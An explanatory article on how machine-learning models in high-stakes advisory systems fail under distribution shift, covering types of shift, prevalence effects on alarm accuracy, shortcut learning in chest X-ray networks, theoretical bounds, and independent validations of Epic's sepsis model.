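# Robustness and Transparency of Machine Learning Under Distribution Shift in High-Stakes Use

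## Distribution shift and AI advisory systems

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To get early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a hospital can give past patients' records to a learning algorithm, which finds patterns that came before the illness. The resulting program, called a model, then scores new patients. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can happen when a model is moved to another hospital or country, or as time passes, and it is a common reason why a model that did well in tests does badly in practice.

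Many such models are part of advisory systems, also called decision support systems, which give a person a score, a warning or a recommendation and leave the decision to that person. Doctors, weather forecasters, loan officers and military commanders use these systems. In principle the person catches the model's mistakes, but a model that has stopped working usually looks the same on the screen as one that works. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, a paper on software for detecting shift in health data, call it a "silent failure" when a model keeps making predictions, with no warning, after the statistical assumptions behind them have stopped holding.

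### Fitting and testing a model

In supervised learning every training example pairs an input, x, with the correct answer, y, which practitioners call the label. For a sepsis model, x holds things like age, vital signs and laboratory values, and y records whether the patient went on to develop sepsis. Developers pick a loss function ℓ, which puts a number on how wrong a prediction is, and the algorithm searches for the function f with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

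$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Anything that predicts y in the training data lowers this average, including shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right answer in that data but may not elsewhere.

A model could also get a low average error by memorising its examples, so developers hold some examples back and use the error on these as the usual test score. This score is a fair forecast of later performance only if the later data come from the same source. Most of machine learning relies on this condition. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) gives its standard name, the IID assumption, which means that training data and new data are independent draws from the same distribution.

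Write P for the training distribution, Q for the distribution in deployment, and R for the average loss over a whole distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, splits the deployment error in two:

$$R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

The last term, Δ, is the added error caused by the change in distribution. A held-out test estimates only the first term. A bigger test set from the same hospital makes that estimate more precise but gives no information about Δ. Data from P are called in-distribution, and data from different conditions are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

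Medical statisticians distinguish internal validation, which uses data from the population that supplied the training data, from external validation, which uses patients from a different place, period or setting (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). External validation estimates Δ, but only for one particular Q. A good result at a second hospital is therefore encouraging for a third, but doesn't guarantee similar performance there.

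### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label. It factors in two equivalent ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be written as P(x)P(y | x), where P(x) is how common each input is and P(y | x) is the chance of each label given the input. It can also be written as P(y)P(x | y), where P(y) is how common each label is and P(x | y) is how common each input is among cases with that label. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, the first form is convenient for predicting effects from causes and the second for predicting causes from effects. Diagnosis is usually the second kind of problem, because diseases cause symptoms.

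In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a hospital might start to receive older patients, while the risk for a patient of a given age with given test results stays the same. A model that had learned P(y | x) perfectly for every possible input would still estimate it correctly, but real models learn it well only where they have many training examples. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes a failure of this kind, in which a hospital updates its screening procedure and measurements that were rare in the training data become common. The model had few examples from which to learn how those measurements relate to the outcome.

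In **label shift**, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. More people have influenza in January than in July, but influenza looks the same in both months. What does change is P(y | x). The same cough and fever more probably mean influenza in January, so a model with accurate probabilities in July will understate the risk in winter until someone recalibrates it. (The literature also calls this prior probability shift, target shift and half a dozen other things.)

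**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and correct answer that a new P(y) cannot account for. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. After such a change, an applicant with the same income and debts has a different chance of defaulting. In medicine, a new treatment can cause concept shift for a model that predicts how a disease will progress.

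Real episodes usually involve more than one type of shift. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a US hospital where COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Daily alerts from its sepsis algorithm rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to withdraw the algorithm. The changed relationship is concept shift, and the fall in true cases is a change in P(y).

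The type of shift determines which remedies work. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examined systems that abstain when they are not confident enough to answer. When requests outside a system's scope rose to 30% of the traffic, a label shift, the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Reweighting for the exact new mix restored this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting by inputs did not help when P(y | x) changed, because P(x) stayed the same. Recalibrating on newly labelled examples helped when the change was small, but it roughly halved the share of requests answered. When the change was twice as severe, the recalibrated system abstained on every request.

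Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. A rise in feverish patients at a clinic might mean that more people have influenza, or that a nearby clinic has closed and its patients now come to this one. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing about the closure. Zhao thinks the most common mistake in the field is to name a shift without checking whether the part that is supposed to stay stable plausibly does.

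### From data source to decision

In an advisory system, a model turns data into a score, which is shown to a person who makes the decision. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes most of this process for a commercial sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a US health system with nine hospitals. Staff matched the model's input fields (age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures) to their local equivalents. Every 15 minutes, the model gave each adult in hospital a score from 0 to 100, which was not a percentage risk. In live use, a score that crossed a threshold would trigger an alert, and a nurse or doctor would decide what to do. In this trial, clinicians could not see the scores while the researchers checked them.

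Shift can enter at every stage, beginning with the source of the data. Populations, equipment and record-keeping conventions change. *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* mentions diagnosis codes that health authorities retire or introduce, so that a field the model relies on is no longer filled in or contains values that were not in its training data.

Stale records are a less obvious source of distribution shift. An entry can be correct when it is made but later become wrong. For example, a medication list may still show a drug that the patient has stopped taking, or a map may still show a building's former use. Old and new entries have the same format, so the model treats them alike. If the training records were current and the live ones are not, the same recorded x now goes with a different y. This amounts to concept shift in the recorded data, even though the drug's effects have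 not changed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in its guidance on advisory systems for military commanders that good data are hard to maintain as well as to gather, and that commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces.

Advisory systems usually clean the record before passing it to the model. The system that Dutta and colleagues studied treated a missing oxygen entry as "room air", which is sensible as long as nurses record oxygen whenever they give it. If a ward moved those notes to another field, the model's input would show patients on oxygen as breathing unaided.

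A model's score becomes advice only when someone sets a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Van Calster and colleagues discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting that up to nine women will have advanced surgery for a benign tumour for every one who has it for cancer. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, so a threshold from one country can be wrong for another even if the patients and model are identical. Display rules can also change what staff see without changing the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, simulated a rule that silences further alerts for eight hours after the first.

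The human decision then feeds back into the data. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* points out that if a hospital intervenes earlier than the one that supplied the training data, fewer of its patients will deteriorate from the same physical state. By the same logic, a warning system that prompts effective early treatment shifts P(y | x) at its own hospital.

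Even the label used to evaluate a model is partly a choice. Dutta and colleagues checked one set of scores for the same patients against three established definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of hospital encounters counted as sepsis, and the model's apparent performance also changed.

### High stakes, robustness and transparency

Official definitions of high-stakes use are based on the type of decision. Under *use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management, agencies should treat an AI use as "high impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, civil rights, access to credit or housing, human health and safety, or critical infrastructure.

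The harms from error in these settings are large, unequal across types of error, and often irreversible. A surgeon cannot undo an operation, and a missed cancer keeps growing. Some settings also yield little evidence, because the events that matter tend to be rare. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) puts the rate at which patients on ordinary wards deteriorate at about 0.02 per patient-day, so a thousand patient-days supply about 20 cases to learn from or test on. CSET notes that data on war are even scarcer.

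Feedback on a model's accuracy also comes late. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that was trained before vaccines existed. Once vaccination spread, the model would dangerously overestimate the risk. A hospital could detect this by tracking accuracy, but it would have to keep labelling new cases, which takes time and expert work, and staff would be acting on outdated estimates in the meantime.

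Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when conditions change or someone tampers with its inputs. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar international definition, the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Transparency is what users and overseers can learn about how a model reaches its outputs and where it works. A system can have either without the other. A short checklist with published weights is fully transparent but may fail badly in a new population, while an opaque model may still perform well there. When a model's performance does drop, transparency is useful if it lets somebody notice.

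### Measuring performance when prevalence changes

In a system that raises an alarm for every patient who scores above a threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition who do not. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct. For the person who has to answer the alarm, PPV is the most important of the three measures.

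AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not require a threshold and depends only on how the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues remark that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC, although even women at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

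PPV differs from the other measures in that it depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}$$

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.94 is moved from a hospital where 7.1% of patients have sepsis to one where 2.2% do.

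| Per 10,000 patients | Prevalence 7.1% | Prevalence 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 710 | 220 |
| Correct alarms (60% of them) | 426 | 132 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,290 | 9,780 |
| False alarms (6% of them) | 557 | 587 |
| PPV | 43% | 18% |

This is pure label shift. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are the same at both hospitals because they depend on P(x | y), which has not changed. But nearly half of the alarms at the first hospital are for patients with sepsis, compared with fewer than one in five at the second. An alarm multiplies the odds of sepsis by 0.60/0.06, or ten, at both hospitals, but the odds before the alarm are about 1 to 13 at the first and 1 to 44 at the second.

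The table's inputs are realistic, but they come from three health systems. Wong and colleagues measured the two prevalences in Oregon and Ohio and the specificity in Georgia. Across their four sites, specificity ranged from 0.83 to 0.96 at the same sensitivity, so hospitals differ in more than prevalence and the table does not give any real hospital's PPV.

The effect becomes drastic with rarer conditions. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test was repeatedly positive. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, but only about 2 in 10,000 women like her had HIV at the time, so the probability that she was infected was around 4%.

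They conclude that AUROC can mislead hospitals that are choosing a warning system. In their illustration, a score with an AUROC of 0.93 produces 16 calls a day per 100 patients, of which about one in nine is justified. A score with an AUROC of 0.88 produces six calls, of which about one in three is justified, but it catches 70% of deteriorating patients, compared with 85% for the first score. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC is not misleading, because it is meant to measure ranking, not usefulness. They agree that no AUROC, however high, can establish that a model is worth using. Before adopting a model, a hospital needs to know the PPV at its own prevalence and threshold, which it cannot learn from the developer's test set.

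## Why trained models fail when conditions change

In the two-hospital example, PPV fell although the model ranked patients equally well at both hospitals. When a real model is used in a new place, its ranking often gets worse too. A common cause is shortcut learning, in which a model comes to rely on features whose relation to the answer does not hold everywhere people will use the model. These features are called shortcuts or spurious features, while those whose relation to the answer does hold in all those places are called core features.

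### An example with two features

Suppose a model has to detect pneumonia from two yes-or-no features of a chest X-ray. The core feature is a cloudy patch in the lung. It matches the diagnosis in 80% of patients at every hospital, meaning it is present in 80% of patients with pneumonia and absent in 80% of those without. The spurious feature is a style of metal marker that technicians lay on the patient to show left and right. At the training hospital, the ward with the sickest patients happens to use its own style, so the marker matches the diagnosis 95% of the time. At a new hospital, technicians choose between the styles at random, so the marker matches only 50% of the time. At both hospitals, half of the patients have pneumonia, and the two features vary independently among patients with the same diagnosis.

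| Per 1,000 patients | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and marker both match | 760 | 400 |
| Only the marker matches | 190 | 100 |
| Only the patch matches | 40 | 400 |
| Neither matches | 10 | 100 |
| Correct answers if the model follows the marker | 950 | 500 |
| Correct answers if the model uses only the patch | 800 | 800 |

When the patch and the marker point to the same answer, there is nothing to decide. They conflict in 230 of the 1,000 training cases, and the marker is right in 190 of those, so the rule with the fewest training errors follows the marker every time. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted evidence, arrives at the same rule. With each feature coded as +1 or −1, the best weight is the logarithm of the feature's odds of matching:

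$$w_{\text{patch}}=\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}\approx 1.39\qquad w_{\text{marker}}=\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 2.94$$

When the marker and the patch conflict, the model follows the marker. The patch therefore affects only the model's confidence, which is 99% when the two features agree and 83% when they conflict. At the new hospital they conflict in half of all cases, and the model is right in only 20% of those cases, though it is still 83% confident. Its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while a model that used only the patch would stay at 80%.

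More patients from the training hospital would not help. They would only make the estimates of the same two weights more precise, because following the marker is the best policy there, as it would be at any other hospital where the marker matched more than 80% of the time. If a hospital reversed the two styles, so that the marker matched 5% of the time, the model would be right 5% of the time. In the terms used earlier, this is concept shift, because the same patch and marker now imply a different chance of pneumonia, even though the disease looks the same in the lung.

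Neural networks have a further tendency that makes this worse. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe it as simplicity bias: when several cues predict the label, networks tend to fit the ones that are easiest to learn, such as a background texture or a watermark. Their examples include a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. So a network may rely on a spurious feature even when a harder core feature would have predicted the label just as well. The held-out test data usually contain the same tags and the same snow, and the test score stays high. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues that had nothing to do with the sums.)

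### Underspecification

In the example's training data, the marker matches the label more often than the patch does. Suppose instead that both matched it 80% of the time. A model that followed the marker would then have the same test score as one that followed the patch, and the training data would give no reason to prefer either. At the new hospital, the marker model would be right half the time and the patch model 80% of the time.

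D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

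The 56-point fall in the average is the Δ in the earlier formula, the error that the shift adds. The 24-fold increase in the spread reflects underspecification. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary photographs, but some did noticeably better than others on pixelated ones, though they differed only by chance. A developer who had only the ordinary test scores would have almost no basis for choosing between them.

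D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar test on models that read photographs of the retina, using images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. This means a vendor can retrain such a model, get the same test score as before, and deliver a model that behaves differently on the buyer's equipment. Buyers can check for this by testing the model on images from that equipment.

### What theory can guarantee

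Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly a model can do after a shift. Let H be the set of all the rules that a learning method could produce for a yes-or-no problem. As before, R_P(h) and R_Q(h) are the errors of a rule h in training conditions and in deployment, here the share of cases it gets wrong. Leaving out a term that allows for estimating the divergence from limited samples, the bound is:

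$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P,Q)+\lambda$$

The divergence d(P, Q) measures how much the training and deployment inputs differ, based on how often the rules in H disagree with each other. Any two of these rules disagree on some fraction of training inputs and some fraction of deployment inputs. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½d(P, Q). This calculation needs no labels, so a hospital could estimate the divergence before confirming any diagnoses. In practice, it can approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart. The worse the classifier does, the smaller the estimate.

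The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of R_P and R_Q that any single rule in H achieves. If λ is large, no rule in H works well on both P and Q, and training on one is not a promising way to get a good model for the other.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the rule with the lowest joint error. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate in deployment is at most their disagreement rate in training plus ½d. In training, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h\*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound.

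The pneumonia example shows how loose the bound can be. Let H contain two rules, "follow the marker" and "follow the patch". They disagree on 23% of cases at the training hospital and 50% at the new one, so ½d is 0.27. The patch rule has the lowest joint error, so λ is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The marker rule's bound is 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.72, and its actual error at the new hospital is 0.50. The patch rule's bound is 0.87, and its actual error is 0.20. Both bounds are correct, but they rank the rules in the wrong order because d and λ are the same for every rule in H and only the training error differs. The bound is useful for judging whether two settings are close enough for a transfer to work, but not for choosing the model that will transfer best.

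A bigger problem is that nobody can calculate λ without labelled cases from deployment. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, no algorithm can do without such cases. One of its examples uses closely spaced points along a line, where the odd-numbered points are training cases with label 0 and the even-numbered points are deployment cases with label 1. The learner can choose only a threshold rule, which predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Each point has one fixed label, so this is covariate shift, and the divergence is tiny because the two sets of points are interleaved. But a threshold rule that is perfect in training predicts 0 almost everywhere, so it is wrong on nearly all deployment cases.

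No algorithm can avoid this problem. If the even-numbered points had label 0 instead, the learner would receive exactly the same data, labelled odd points and unlabelled even ones, and the same rule would be perfect. An algorithm can't tell the two cases apart, so it can't be right in both. The example is contrived, but it shows that a small divergence plus covariate shift is not enough to guarantee success. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly concludes that, under covariate shift and even stronger assumptions, guarantees are unachievable without strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large training samples.

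Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption, drawn from knowledge of the world, that links the setting where the model was trained to the one where it is used. For a spam filter that moves to a new user, the assumption might be that people mostly agree on what spam is. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) argues that the link has to be causal. In its theorem, a predictor that uses only the causes of the outcome does as well as possible in every setting, while one that uses spurious features will fail in some setting. Much of this follows from the definitions, since the paper defines a spurious feature as one whose relation to the outcome changes in some setting. The theorem also assumes that the causes produce the outcome in the same way everywhere, which a new treatment can make false. And it is hard to apply to diagnosis, because a cloudy patch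 in the lung is an effect of pneumonia, not a cause. Still, some training methods start from the same idea, such as invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across several hospitals.

### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

The marker in the pneumonia example is based on a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

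The network, trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH, had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled result was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH, so knowing which hospital an image came from helped a lot in predicting the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both places. The metal left-right markers were strong clues, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

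The researchers then tested this explanation with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on held-out images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who chose between the two models by their held-out scores would therefore have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

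The gain on held-out images is more certain than the loss in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Networks trained at just one of the two hospitals did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained. The study's firmest finding is that pooling data from hospitals with different rates of disease can inflate a test score.

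Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers had few X-rays of infected patients, and many combined positive images from one source with negative images from another. Any difference between the sources then matched the diagnosis every time. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way, using 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, and over 100,000 negative images from NIH. The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

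After heat maps of the influential parts of each image highlighted the left-right markers, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a million-fold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. To check other explanations for the drop in performance, they tested simpler models, which had just as large a drop. So did the original models when the researchers counted as positive only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

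Even the performance the networks kept in Spain may have come partly from a shortcut, because they used the position of the patient's shoulders, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, and that testing at another hospital may not reveal a shortcut. Some shortcuts could even work at almost every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube instead of the disease could score well on archived images from anywhere but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

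Careful data collection can remove some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check whether sharpness or contrast alone can separate positive from negative images. These properties could separate the images in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The curated datasets could still contain shortcuts that the researchers did not test for.

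### Larger models and broader data

All of these were small networks trained on narrow data. Large models now learn from enormous collections of images and text, in which any one background or marker appears alongside many different answers. This variety might weaken spurious correlations, so the problem may disappear with scale.

Whether extra data help depends on what they contain. More X-rays from one hospital leave the marker as predictive as before, while X-rays from many hospitals help if the marker matches the diagnosis at some and not at others. But the pooled model of Zech and colleagues could use a shortcut because its training data included a second hospital. D'Amour and colleagues found that underspecification persisted in a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger image collection.

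In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for spurious features in 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong and picked out errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that led the model to answer "rainy" when the sun was shining. For each error, they generated ten images with the feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The table compares some of the results with those on ordinary questions from the same sources, and gives model sizes as numbers of adjustable weights.

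| Model | Ordinary questions | Generated images with the misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion | 73.1% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion | 78.2% | 38.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 79.8% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 77.6% | 42.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 85.5% | 50.0% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on the misleading images, and the two Qwen models were about equal on the misleading ones. These figures don't measure how often such errors happen in normal use, because Yang and colleagues selected the cases for their difficulty. But o3 still scored close to chance, although it was not one of the three models used in the selection. The gap between the columns also doesn't isolate the feature's effect, since one column uses real images and the other uses generated ones.

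Extra training on misleading images raised a small Qwen model's accuracy to 78.4% on misleading features it had not seen before, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by about 14 points. This trade-off helps explain why the problem persists. An umbrella is a useful cue for rain because people with umbrellas are usually standing in it. As with the marker at the training hospital, a model that stops using the cue answers fewer questions correctly wherever the cue still works.

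Language models can also pick up spurious features in post-training, when developers teach an already trained model to give good answers. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted such features in the training examples for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. In one case, the correct answers contained an irrelevant date and the incorrect ones did not. They compared training sets in which 10% of the examples had the planted pattern with sets in which 90% did. They made this comparison for three training methods, using tasks that covered mathematics, questions about documents, and instructions with constraints.

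Accuracy often fell with the higher share. It dropped sharply when most of the training examples had "no answer" as the correct response to a question about a document, but some of the mathematics results stayed level or rose slightly. No training method was the most robust on every task. Methods that learn from comparisons of good and bad answers did better in mathematics, while plain imitation of good answers did better on most of the document tasks. Shuieh and colleagues think larger models may be more robust overall, but call their evidence on this inconclusive.

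The models in both papers date from 2025 or earlier. Current models are much more capable and may well do better on the same tests, but their higher scores on ordinary benchmarks are weak evidence of that. Of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested, o3 scored highest on ordinary questions, yet its accuracy was 35 points lower on the misleading images.

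## Accuracy lost in hospitals, weather forecasting and driving

The chest X-ray networks were research models, but the sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software, is in daily use. Dutta and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. It is also one of the few commercial models that independent teams have tested at many hospitals.

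### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In its documentation, Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected the independent results in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. A 2021 study of 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63. With the alarm threshold set at a score of 6, the model detected a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. Across nine hospitals in one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72.

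One suspected cause is a shortcut much like the chest tube. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. A score that rises after the order looks accurate in a test but tells the doctor nothing new. Another Michigan study, which Dutta and colleagues summarise, found an AUROC of 0.62 overall and 0.47 when it counted only the scores from before treatment began. (One evaluation elsewhere did find 0.83, but it relied on billing codes to identify sepsis.)

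Version 2 came out in 2022 and uses a different type of model, an ensemble of decision trees. Each hospital can fine-tune the model's parameters on the hospital's own past records. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, starting when each one switched to the new version. All four had fine-tuned it first. For each site, the researchers measured the model's performance at the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

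| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Version 1 kept running in the background, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and its PPV was between 0.07 and 0.14. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold, but 74% to 87% of its alarms were false. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon or Emory, because so few of its patients had sepsis.

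Some of the differences in AUROC come from the patients rather than the model, because AUROC depends partly on how much patients differ from one another. A model can rank someone with sepsis above someone with a sprained wrist much more easily than above another patient in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues found this pattern within a single health system, where the AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Michigan and Oregon, which had the two lowest AUROCs in the table, supplied data only from large referral centres, which treat more complicated cases.

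The thresholds are a more practical problem. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, patients whose highest score was between 14 and 36 would no longer set off an alarm. Some of them have sepsis, so the model would catch fewer than 60% of cases. Nothing on the screen would show that it was missing more cases, and staff might even welcome having fewer alarms. If Emory copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would catch more than 60% of its cases but have more false alarms to answer. After fine-tuning, each hospital in effect has its own model, so there's no reason to expect a score of 30 to mean the same thing in both places.

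Patel and colleagues describe two groups in which the same threshold was used for an Epic tool that predicts death within a year. At a threshold of 45, the tool predicted 63% of deaths among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, but only 23% among people aged 65 or older in the south-eastern US.

All four of Wong and colleagues' sites had fine-tuned version 2, so the effect of fine-tuning can't be separated from that of the new model in their study. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without fine-tuning at three hospitals around Boston, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The AUROC was 0.86, and the model caught 62% of cases with a PPV of 14.5%. With a locally trained version in the same region, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of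 0.89 and a PPV of 20% at nearly the same sensitivity. Sepsis was about equally common in the two studies, but they measured it somewhat differently. This rough comparison suggests that most of the improvement over version 1 came from the new model and a smaller part from local training.

Two features of the four-site study may make version 2 look more accurate than it is. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompted those orders could help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since recorded sepsis did not become more common after the switch. Dutta and colleagues also got good results when clinicians could not see the scores. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, when the model gives no reliable score without a blood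 count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the threshold that caught 60% of the included cases caught about 42% of all cases.

These results also count each hospital stay once, using its highest score, whereas staff have to deal with alarms one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues instead went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alarms for every correct one. The usual method gives higher figures partly because it looks only at the last eight hours before sepsis begins, so it ignores any false alarms that the same patient set off earlier. Silencing alarms for eight hours after each one reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often silenced a later correct one.

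### Epic's figures and independent ones

Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of Epic's tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table shows the five tools with more than one independent study.

| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled independent AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
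| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

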